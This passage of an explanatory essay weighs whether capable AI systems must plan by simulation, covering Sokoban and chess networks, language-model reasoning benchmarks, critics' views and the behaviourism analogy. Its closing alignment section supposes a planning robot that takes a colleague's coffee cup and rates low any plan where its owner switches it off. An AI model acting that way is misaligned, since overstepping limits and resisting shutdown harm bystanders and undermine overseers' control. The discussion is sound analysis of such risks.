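Reward training may not produce a planner in every task that calls for one. This network is unusually well suited to Sokoban. It stores its activations in a grid that matches the board, applies the same weights to every square, and repeats its layers before each move. A network with the same number of layers and repeats but no grid solved only 74 per cent of the levels. The designers didn't write a planning procedure, but they chose an architecture that made one easier to learn. Training also took hundreds of millions of steps or more,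 on puzzles that shared the same rules and kind of goal.

The experiments also do not show that planning was necessary, because they show how one successful kind of network works, and another kind might succeed without planning. An ordinary deep network without memory solved 96 per cent of the same levels. But Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of that type too, so it is a less plausible example of success without planning.

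The chess results are little evidence of what reward alone can do, because Leela's network learned to copy the results of searches. They are more relevant to amortised planning, because they show that the trained network can do some of the looking ahead itself. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may also be true of the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search, which is similar to Leela's in design and strength. If so, the best-known counterexample to premise 3 is weaker, though the premise would still have to allow for planning that is partial, fast and mixed with recognition.

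### What a fixed number of layers allows

A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it acts. It can do many in parallel, so it may be able to follow several lines of play at once. But a conclusion that depends on another has to be computed in a later layer.

The Sokoban network has nine layers of calculation per move, counting repeats, and each can extend a route by about one square. On a 20-by-20 board, its routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. It can plan 50 steps ahead only because it carries its unfinished plan over from one move to the next. Standing still for six moves gives it 54 more layers of calculation, so walking in a circle can be useful.

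Leela's network can't gain time in this way. It uses the same 15 layers for easy and hard positions, and it carries nothing over to the next move. It may recognise a familiar combination of several moves in a single step, so the number of layers doesn't set an exact limit on how many moves ahead it can look. But a long enough unfamiliar line will exceed what the layers can work through. The faint traces of the seventh move fit this, as does the declining accuracy of other chess networks on longer checkmates.

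Enlarging the board can make Sokoban puzzles as hard as we like, so no fixed amount of calculation per move will be enough for all of them. On Guez and colleagues' hardest levels, a nine-layer network solved 80 per cent in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94 per cent, but took ten hours.

To plan further ahead, a network therefore needs some way to continue computing. It can repeat its layers and store the results, as the Sokoban network does, or an outside program can call it repeatedly, as Leela's search does. A language model can also write out an intermediate result and read it back before continuing.

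## Language models: predicting text, reasoning in text and planning

A language model is a network that has learned to predict text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The first large models learned this from human writing, so they looked like pure pattern recognisers. Several researchers were impressed by these models but still thought the models would need search to become generally intelligent.

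### Forecasts that language models would need search

Steven Byrnes made an early version of this argument in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020; AGI is artificial general intelligence). Someone who can't find the camouflaged animal in a picture can keep looking, and may suddenly see it after a minute. But GPT-3, the leading model of the time, ran its text through 96 layers for each token, however hard the question was. Byrnes thought such a network might learn to imitate the first tenth of a second or so of a brain's search, but could never continue the search past that point.

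Byrnes also argued that some skills are much easier to learn forwards than backwards. For example, it's fairly simple to work out what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, but much harder to look at a theorem and know at once that differentiating is the right first step. A network could learn such shortcuts, but probably only after something had explored the forward direction many times and stored the results, which is amortised planning. Byrnes had very low confidence in the essay and added a note in 2023 warning readers not to assume the author still agreed with most of it.

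Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a different reason in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023). He said language models could blend things they had read, such as Harry Potter and a rapper's style, but he didn't expect systems to "truly step beyond their training data" without powerful search. He gave the example of AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, which the program couldn't have copied from human games. AlphaGo rated the move as unlikely but plausible, and then found by searching that it was very good.

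In Patel's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that the final system would include a large language model with "additional planning search on top". He expected better models to need less search. By his estimate, older chess programs looked at millions of moves for each decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions and a human grandmaster at a few hundred moves.

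### What a chain of thought changed

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, removes the limit that Byrnes described. Within one pass through the network, information only moves up from layer to layer. But the token that comes out at the top goes back in at the bottom, so the next pass can build on it. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers can do up to 96,000 layers of calculation in sequence. However, it can only send information back to the bottom layer through the tokens it writes.

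Suppose a model has to stack three blocks so that A is on B and B is on C. At the start, C is on A, and B is on the table. Putting B on C looks like a good first move because it achieves half the goal, but it leaves A at the bottom of the pile. A model that has to name a move immediately may choose it, while one that can reason in text first may propose the same move, identify the problem and go back. It can then try putting C on the table, B on C and A on B, which works.

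Asking early models to think step by step often improved their answers. François Chollet, a critic of large language models, treats this in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* as evidence that the models didn't understand the question, because the extra words add no information about the task. That isn't a good objection, because multiplying two long numbers on paper adds no information about them either, but it lets a person do more steps.

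Training by reward made models much better at using the extra steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described rewarding one version of its model, R1-Zero, for correct answers and the right format, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought and more often rechecked a step or tried another approach. Its accuracy on a set of American mathematics competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's but couldn't get it to work well, partly because text can continue in so many ways and partly because a good value function was hard to train.

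The change was also clear on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed in 2019 to test how well a system copes with novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores without extended reasoning rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent at about $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at over $20,000 per puzzle.

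OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, an online post, quotes speculation that it searched for a program written in ordinary language and then carried it out. The scores fit that description, since a search usually gains less and less from each extra dollar. They would also fit a simpler method, in which a model writes many separate answers and a program keeps the most common one. The next version of the puzzles encouraged similar methods. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a competition with 1,455 teams. Its main theme was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one puzzle. The best entry solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles.

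The forecasters were right that models would need to do more work when answering, but this didn't have to involve a separate search program. Hassabis partly anticipated this in 2024 when he suggested that a system might chain thoughts together as it searched.

The model that solved the blocks puzzle was planning by simulation, as defined here, because it predicted what its moves would lead to, played out more than one sequence and chose between them by their results. Many chains of thought don't involve this kind of planning. A model may write out a memorised recipe or follow a single line of reasoning without considering another. The text also may not determine the answer, so showing that a model is planning takes evidence beyond its chain of thought.

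### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence of planning inside a model that was writing without a chain of thought. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of that line to look for a rhyme.

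The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. They repeated the experiment on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time. The chosen word also affected the words before it, because the model had to build a sentence that could end that way.

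This is similar to what the Sokoban network does when it starts a route at the target and works backwards, and it's good evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can prepare for a later one. It's weaker evidence of simulation because, although the model had two candidate endings, the experiment doesn't show that it imagined both lines and picked the better one.

Smaller models do less of this. Nainani and colleagues found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) that a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma improvised on the rhyming task. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The more capable ones could settle on a word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" rather than "a" before it. They also often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the largest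 rarely planned far ahead. This ability seems to grow with size, but it wouldn't get a model far through a long task without written reasoning.

### Block puzzles in disguise

Stacking blocks is a standard test of planning because the rules are simple and a computer can check every plan. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, which includes hundreds of block problems and a disguised version of the same problems. The disguised version replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, so picking up a block might become "attack". The model still gets all the rules, which are unchanged, but it can no longer rely on anything it has read about stacking blocks.

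In a 2024 follow-up, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They also ran Fast Downward, a classical planning program that searches through possible actions using rules written in a formal language.

| System | Ordinary blocks | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about a third | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
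| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's sharp drop in score suggests that it was mostly relying on familiar wording. Reasoning helped o1-preview on both versions, but it still lost nearly half its score when the problems were disguised, and it solved only about 24 per cent of ordinary problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. Renaming the actions wouldn't affect a planner that works only from the rules. Still, a lower score on the disguised version doesn't prove that a model isn't planning, because people would probably also make more mistakes if they had to remember that "attack" means "pick up".

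The gap soon narrowed. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used harder problems from an international planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of 360, and LAMA, a strong classical planner, solved 204. When the researchers disguised the names in the problems, GPT-5 solved about 150. GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to current models' limits. They do show that a general language model could match a specialised search program on the kind of problem the program was built for, and that familiar words still helped the model.

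### Proofs, software and experiments

The achievements of 2026 are far more impressive than stacking blocks, but they are harder to interpret because nobody controlled what the models already knew or how they worked.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was in Lean a day after the models found it. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step. A few months earlier, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force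 search. We would expect this from premise 4, because there are far too many candidates to search blindly, so something has to recognise the promising ones.

Nobody could have found these results by recalling an answer, since none existed. But planning is unusually easy in mathematics. The rules are known exactly, so a model can work out the consequences of a step without learning how the world behaves. Writing down a step in a proof is also the same as taking it, and a wrong step only wastes time.

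AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This requires some long-term organisation, but much of the work may be trial and error. An agent can change the code, run the tests, read the error message and change the code again. By Albus's distinction, this is like the coffee robot trying one door after another, and isn't planning. It works well in software because most mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Simulation matters more when a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo, for example before an agent deletes the only copy of a database.

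Trying experiments at random also takes a lot of computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks in AI. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments. On this measure, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

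Of these three kinds of achievement, choosing good experiments comes closest to testing whether a model can compare actions before taking them, because a researcher needs some idea of what each possible result would reveal. But an experienced researcher may also recognise a promising experiment without imagining its results, and so may a model that has read a vast number of papers. TasteVal measured how good the choices were, which doesn't show which process produced them.

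### What the critics say now

Hassabis still sees planning as a weakness. He told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. But according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), he now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029.

Yann LeCun is much more sceptical. He described the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In an interview, *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), he argues that reasoning is a kind of search and that language models can't search because they "just produce an answer, a token". He calls chain of thought a very inefficient workaround. He proposes instead training a model on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract description of what will happen. If you let go of a pen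 standing on your hand, such a model should predict that it will fall, without trying to predict the exact direction.

LeCun has a financial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build such models. Gamble's investment firm is one of its backers. A single pass does produce only a token, but that doesn't show what the system can do over many passes. A single pass of Leela's chess network produces only move probabilities and an evaluation, yet Leela can search. LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols. This exception covers most of the achievements that critics of the argument would cite.

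Richard Sutton objects to where language models get their knowledge. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that a model can switch to another approach to a mathematics problem after finding a mistake. Sutton answered that models are never really surprised, because unexpected events don't change them. He considered mathematics a special case, "more like standard planning", since nobody has to learn its rules from the physical world.

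Sutton's own proposal is for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which outlines the proposal, says "We need world models and planning." In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton went further and said that the field had no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero is a counterexample, since it learned its own model of Go and used it to search. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself, which is more defensible.

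Sutton is right that most deployed models don't update their weights after a surprise. That is an important limit on learning, but it doesn't show that they can't predict or plan. A person who can't form new long-term memories could still work out the next few moves in a chess game.

Chollet has changed his position more than the other sceptics. He writes in his textbook that deep networks, like insects, map immediate stimuli to immediate responses, while people imagine possible futures and make long-term plans. But he also describes o3 there as the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, by which he means the ability to handle new problems. He still objects that o3 failed many puzzles that people find very easy and that it was extremely expensive to run. He points out that a program with enough computing power could solve ARC-AGI by testing every possible rule, and that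 nobody would call that intelligent.

When Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, he told Fast Company Middle East that models know more than people do but are bad at recombining what they know (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*). The new test consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to press buttons, see what happens and build a causal model of the game. This makes it a better test of premise 2 than the older puzzles, which show the solver everything at the start. Chollet also warned that even a near-perfect score wouldn't show human-level ability, because each game takes only a few minutes to learn.

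### Training models to predict what actions do

Researchers can test the claim that language models can't predict the results of actions. Zhu explains why text prediction might teach this skill. If a text records what an agent saw, what it did, what it saw next and so on, then predicting the next token sometimes means predicting an action, which is what a policy does, and sometimes its result, which is what a world model does. The same network can learn both. But Zhu cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences and still be wrong about unfamiliar actions or long series of events.

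The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained language models to predict what a computer will show after an agent's next action, given the history of the session. The training data came from more than 10 million sessions in seven settings, including command lines, web searches and phone apps. In one case, the model simulated several steps in text to predict the output of a command that fetched data from a local web server and passed it to another program. It reasoned that a missing piece of software meant the server had never started, so the fetch would fail silently, and the second program would receive nothing and report a particular error.

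On a test of 2,170 such predictions, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, and the model it was trained from scored 54.7. GPT-5.4, which hadn't had this training, scored 58.3. None of these scores is high, and all the models did badly at predicting web searches, where the best score was 37.8. But the results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that language models are completely incapable of predicting consequences.

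The Qwen Team then used the model as a practice environment for other agents, much as Dyna uses its world model to train stored values. Practising with simulated searches in invented worlds raised an agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6.

The simulator probably trained the agent better than the real search engine did because the researchers told it to leave complete answers out of its search results, so the agent had to learn to open the pages. The real search engine often gave the answer straight away. When the researchers trained agents to use office software and similar tools, a simulator without special instructions made little difference. The score on one test fell from 32.4 to 31.5, but rose to 36.1 when the simulator had more detailed instructions. A simulator can therefore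 provide better practice than the real world, but only if somebody knows what the agent needs to practise.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict results and then used the same model as an agent, with no further training. It improved on all seven tests, including these five:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
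| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Collecting facts from the web (WideSearch) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Everyday digital tasks (Claw-Eval) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v4) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The model's chains of thought suggest why. On command-line tasks, it sometimes wrote down what it expected before acting, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent after the training. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would determine where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed, so the model kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first and added the list's addresses to the known recipients. The better prediction led directly to a better action, as we'd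 expect if the model was using its predictions to choose what to do.

However, one example can't establish that this explains the improvement in general. Predicting a computer's output also exercises reasoning, background knowledge and the ability to follow a long text, any of which could help an agent. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to give another copy of the model the same amount of reward training on reasoning tasks that don't involve predicting the results of actions. The Qwen Team cites related work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who had agents learn to predict the output of their commands during ordinary reward training. This roughly doubled the agents' score on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

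### Refuting the argument or meeting it by another route

Critics of the argument for planning can say that language models refute it. Engineers trained a network to predict text, rewarded it for correct answers and got a system that proves open conjectures, without having to design a planner or a separate world model.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the most striking progress on new problems came when models started to reason at length before answering. That reasoning often includes proposing a step, predicting where it leads and backtracking. On this view, language models do plan by simulation, as the argument requires, but they do it in text, which few people expected.

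The defenders have the better case on ARC-AGI and the block puzzles, where models that had to answer at once did badly and those that could reason first did much better. Bigger models also do more in a single pass, and companies can train a model on its own successful reasoning so that it later needs fewer steps. But some problems, such as Sokoban on larger boards, will always be too long for a single pass.

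But a task can need more computation without needing planning by simulation. Adding two very long numbers takes many steps, for example, but doesn't require imagining an action or its result. Much of what a chain of thought contributes may be similar work, such as carrying out a calculation, keeping track of facts or checking an answer. Premise 3 requires the agent to play out actions and compare where they lead. The mail server example and the blocks puzzle both fit this description. A long proof fits it only if we count each possible line of argument as a course of action, which is reasonable but makes the premise easier to satisfy.

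The success of language models therefore refutes the forecast that engineers would have to add a search program, along with any argument that learning from text and reward can't produce a planner. It moderately supports the view that a capable agent has to try out alternatives before it acts when a problem is new and mistakes have serious consequences. There is much less evidence about the physical world, where LeCun and Sutton expect language models to fail. A model can't look up the exact rules there as it can in mathematics, or simply undo a mistake as it usually can in software.

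## Whether the analogy with behaviourism holds

Many people who doubt that training on text and reward can produce general intelligence say that psychologists have already tried something similar and given up. As an argument, the analogy goes like this:

1. Stimulus-response theory failed as an account of people because it had a certain feature, F.
2. Learning systems of a certain kind, K, also have F.
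3. So systems of kind K will fall short of human ability.

Whether the analogy holds depends on the choice of F and K. Modern systems don't have F if it is defined too narrowly, but a definition that is too broad may not capture the reason behaviourism failed. People who use the analogy rarely specify F or K, and they mean quite different things by it.

### Three versions of the argument

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, wrote in a 2012 *Aeon Magazine* essay that psychologists had largely renounced behaviourism while computer scientists still hoped to build human-like minds "on essentially behaviourist lines". In an abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he says that treating an AGI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

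Deutsch's F is the assumption that knowledge comes from outside, through repeated experience or reward. Following Popper, he thinks that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them. *Aeon* readers discussed one of his examples in the online thread *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*. Deutsch had seen thousands of dates with years that began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when years started to begin with 20. A reader replied that this only counts against very naive statistical methods. People don't study a list of dates in isolation, and a learner that also knew how numbers work would expect 2000 to follow 1999.

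Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, accepts that searching for a route to a fixed goal is a good way to build a chess program, but thinks it is the wrong way to build an AGI. An AGI could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Defenders of planning therefore can't easily cite Deutsch for support, because his objection to building an AGI around a fixed goal applies even if the program simulates its moves before it acts.

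The history of psychology gives little support to Deutsch's view that behaviourism failed because it left out creative guessing. He writes that ape cognition "really is behaviouristic", because apes can copy useful behaviour without understanding what it is for. But stimulus-response theory also failed to explain how rats behaved in Tolman's mazes. If apes can't create explanations, rats surely can't, so leaving out creative guessing can't be why the theory failed there.

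Deutsch also wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress whatever towards AGI. This is hard to say of models that prove open conjectures, since their proofs are new knowledge by any ordinary standard. He could reply that people chose the conjectures. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. Current systems may well lack that ability, but lacking it is different from being unable to solve new problems.

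*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* has a narrower target, which is any AI that reinforcement learning controls at the top level. It criticises the behaviourist idea that the strength of a single link between a behaviour and its reward decides what the animal does. It accepts that reinforcement learning works in small parts of a system, where rewards are clear and behaviours are short.

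One of its examples is a student who lives on very little money through years of college and then gets a good job. The reward arrives up to a decade after the behaviour it is supposed to strengthen. Q-learning can learn from delayed rewards, but only after many repetitions, and most people go to college only once. The student may be copying other people, but in that case reward for the student's own past behaviour still doesn't explain the frugality.

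The essay adds that the mechanisms behaviourists introduced to explain such cases weren't a form of reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network is a mixed case because its internal plan explains its moves far better than its history of rewards does, even though it learned to plan through reward training.

The essay also predicts that the computing power needed for reinforcement learning (RL) will explode as tasks get harder, so that Go would take tens of thousands of processor cores and cooking a meal would take all the computing power in "the local galactic cluster". But one person can now train a strong Go program for a few thousand dollars. The author also told a reader that "RL stops working when the other stuff becomes clever". DeepSeek's experience suggests the opposite, since RL greatly improved the reasoning of a network that had already learned a lot from text.

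In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) trace each approach to AI to a school of psychology. They say reinforcement learning came from behaviourism, and deep learning from cognitivism, which replaced behaviourism. They argue that reinforcement learning shares behaviourism's exclusion of internal structure, because an agent's parameters record which actions earn reward without any structured understanding of why.

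They think an ability called *systematicity* is at risk. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Eponon and colleagues cite mathematical language models that solve competition problems but fail when they have to chain two grade-school problems together. Their main point, though, is that the theory behind these systems doesn't guarantee systematicity, and that techniques such as chain of thought are patches. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy needs an extra assumption to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, while in Copernicus's system this follows from the arrangement of the planets.

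That is a good reason to prefer Copernicus's explanation. But an engineer needn't care whether a useful ability follows from the basic theory or from an addition to it, as long as the machine has it reliably. Aizawa also found that symbolic programs don't guarantee systematicity, since their rules could let them write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". So AI didn't inherit the lack of a guarantee from behaviourism in particular. A bare description of neurons and their connections doesn't guarantee systematicity either, but people have it.

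| Version | F: why behaviourism failed | K: what shares the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | It derives knowledge from experience and reward, with no creative guessing | Any program built to meet a fixed objective |
| *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* | The strength of one link between behaviour and reward decides what to do | AI with reinforcement learning in overall control |
| Eponon and colleagues | It leaves out the internal structure of knowledge | Reinforcement learning |

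### Skinner on private behaviour

Skinner considered thought part of his theory. As *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* explains, he fully accepted private events such as thoughts and feelings, and he considered what happens "inside the skin" to be the heart of his position. He treated thinking as behaviour that other people can't see, governed by the same laws as behaviour they can.

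Wasserman (2025) describes in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* how Skinner compared reinforcement with natural selection. Mutations produce accidental traits, and the useful ones survive. In the same way, behaviour varies by accident, and reinforcement selects what works. Skinner thought this might explain even how someone solves a mathematical problem, without assuming a creative mind.

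Wasserman's best example is the violin. Researchers who measured 470 instruments found that the sound holes had changed gradually over several centuries, from simple round openings to the modern f shape, which produces a more powerful sound. The changes were small enough to be accidents of copying, and makers and buyers could have favoured the louder instruments without anyone imagining the final design.

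This shows that a design can improve a great deal without foresight, but the improvement took centuries, and somebody had to build each variant. It also doesn't show what individual makers were thinking, since a maker who imagined only small improvements would leave much the same record. The puzzle of cutting a sheet of paper so that a person can climb through it is a better test, because one person can solve it in an afternoon. Skinner could say that the solver makes cuts privately and that the imagined results reinforce some of them. But someone who predicts what each cut would lead to and chooses by the predicted outcome is planning by simulation, even if Skinner would describe it in other terms. He can therefore answer the charge that behaviourism ignores thought only by including the process that, according to the argument for planning, an agent needs.

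### Deep learning as a vindication

Some defenders of behaviourism now claim that deep learning has proved it right. They treat a prompt as a stimulus, a model's output as its overt behaviour, the hidden layers as its private behaviour, and training as the law of effect. Each word the model writes becomes part of the stimulus for the next, so they see a long answer as a chain of responses and a new sentence as a new combination of old associations. Even a rule of grammar, they say, is just a very abstract regularity in the training text, which a large enough network learns because the rule reduces its errors.

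Language models give some support to the case against Chomsky, because they handle sentences like his "marking papers can be a nuisance" without a built-in grammar, though they learn from far more text than any child hears. However, training a network to predict text differs from learning by the law of effect, which strengthens only responses that the animal has already made. Suppose a learner gives the right next word a probability of one in a million. If it depended on reward, it would need about a million guesses, on average, to get its first reward. A text predictor receives the right word after every guess, right or wrong, so it can start to improve after one example.

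A language model's chain of responses is also unlike the chains Lashley attacked, where each movement triggers the next. The model's next word depends on all the text so far, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rhyme ready before it began the line. Even if the hidden layers are called "private behaviour", they contain learned representations, which Tolman said the stimulus-response theorists had left out.

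In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) makes a more careful case and applies the analogy in the other direction. He asks what the success of AI would tell us about human learning if AI turned out to be a good model of it. Associationism is broader than behaviourism. It holds that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience, and these can link two events as well as a stimulus and a response.

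Rothschild's central observation is that very different AI systems learn by comparing an output with a target and making small corrections. For a language model, the target is the next token. For an image generator, it is the random noise added to a picture. For a game-playing program, it can be the final result or the program's later estimate of who is winning.

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of conditioning with a similar rule in 1972. Suppose food counts as 1, and an animal hears a bell that predicts 0.6 and sees a light that predicts 0.3. Together they predict 0.9, so when food arrives the error is 0.1, and each association grows by a small fraction of that error. Rothschild quotes Rescorla's remark that the rule for training simple networks is virtually identical.

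Sceptics used to argue that such a mechanism was too weak in principle. In 2002, for example, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that networks of this kind couldn't explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks this argument is no longer plausible, and he is clearly right about structured thinking.

But slow, gradual training can produce a model that works through a new problem step by step, and Rothschild says that the resulting model "is not itself associationist". He adds that the networks depend on architectures that no associationist imagined, and that ordinary deep networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without specially designed help.

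Rothschild has good evidence that error-driven learning can produce a system that reasons. As he acknowledges, whether people learn to reason this way is a separate question, because AI systems train on far more data than a person ever encounters and use algorithms with no known counterpart in the brain.

### Training, mechanism and judgement

Much of this disagreement arises because "behaviourist" can describe how a system learns, how it works once it has learned, or how we decide whether it is intelligent. (Byrnes uses the word for something else again, a reward that depends only on outward behaviour.)

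A system's training is behaviourist if the system learns from rewards for what it does. The Sokoban network learns this way, but language models do so only partly, because they learn most of what they know by predicting text, before they receive any reward. In this they resemble Tolman's rats, which learned the maze before there was food in it. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) makes this comparison.

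A system is behaviourist in its mechanism if it has learned only links from situations to responses. If F is the lack of any learned inner representation, no deep network has F, because even an image classifier learns to detect edges, textures and parts of objects. A better candidate for F is the lack of any representation of what actions lead to. Some networks probably have this fault, but the Sokoban network doesn't, even though it learned only from reward. Premise 2 of the analogy therefore has to be checked against what each system has learned, because the training method doesn't settle it.

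Judging intelligence only by results is behaviourist in another sense. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They also describe simulated walking robots, where a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors scored about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers did much worse, while the simple one performed as before. Controllers that worked very differently had earned similar original scores.

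The failure of behaviourism bears mainly on the claim about mechanism. It has some bearing on training, since latent learning is evidence that animals can learn without an obvious reward, but that doesn't tell us what reward can teach a network. Behaviourism's failure is also no reason to stop studying behaviour. Tolman made his case against the stimulus-response theorists by changing what was in the maze and watching where the rats ran, and Cherep and colleagues want researchers to test AI agents in much the same way. Deutsch rejects fixed tests of general intelligence altogether. He expects that we'll recognise an AGI when we see one, which makes his version of the analogy very hard to check.

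### Explaining an organism and building a machine

Even when a machine shares F, the conclusion needs another step. Suppose an early naturalist had proposed that birds fly by spinning propellers. The theory would be false of every bird, but it wouldn't follow that a machine with propellers can't fly.

A theory of how an organism produces a behaviour can fail because the proposed mechanism could never produce it, or because the organism does it another way. Only the first kind of failure tells us much about what engineers can build, and the case against behaviourism includes both kinds. If rats keep track of where food is, it doesn't follow that a machine must. Lashley argued that a pianist plays too fast for each movement to be triggered by the sensation of the last one. That is a limit on what the mechanism can do, but it depends on the speed of nerves, and electronic signals are far faster.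 Chomsky's point about new sentences applies better to machines, because any system, biological or electronic, that could only repeat responses it had already learned would fail to understand new sentences.

Machines can also get far more practice than people. A theory that children need millions of rewarded attempts to learn to talk would be false, because no child gets that many, but a company can train a network on that many. This difference weakens the analogy most for tasks that stay the same, because extra practice helps much less when it didn't cover the goal or the situation.

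If an objection to behaviourism applies to machines, researchers no longer need the comparison with psychology, because they can test the machine itself. For example, they can let an agent explore a maze without reward, show it a reward in one room, and then see whether it takes the right route from the entrance on its first attempt.

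## What planning by simulation means for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Whether an AI plans matters here because a planner can take harmful actions that nobody rewarded it for.

### From planning to goals

Some people who worry about advanced AI use the case for planning as the start of a longer argument:

1. To solve a hard new problem, an AI has to propose plans, predict what each would lead to, evaluate the results and try again.
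2. The part that evaluates results acts as a goal, because the AI keeps the plans it rates highly and drops the rest.
3. The plan with the highest rating may use harmful means that appeared in no training example.
4. As an AI becomes more capable, it predicts further ahead and starts to choose between distant futures. Most ways of ranking those futures would leave no place for people.

Suppose the kitchen has run out of coffee. A coffee robot that works by habit goes through its usual movements and comes back with an empty cup. A robot that plans, using an evaluator that counts only cups delivered, may take a full cup from somebody's desk, which nobody trained it to do or thought to forbid. The same evaluator would also give a low rating to any plan in which the owner switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee.

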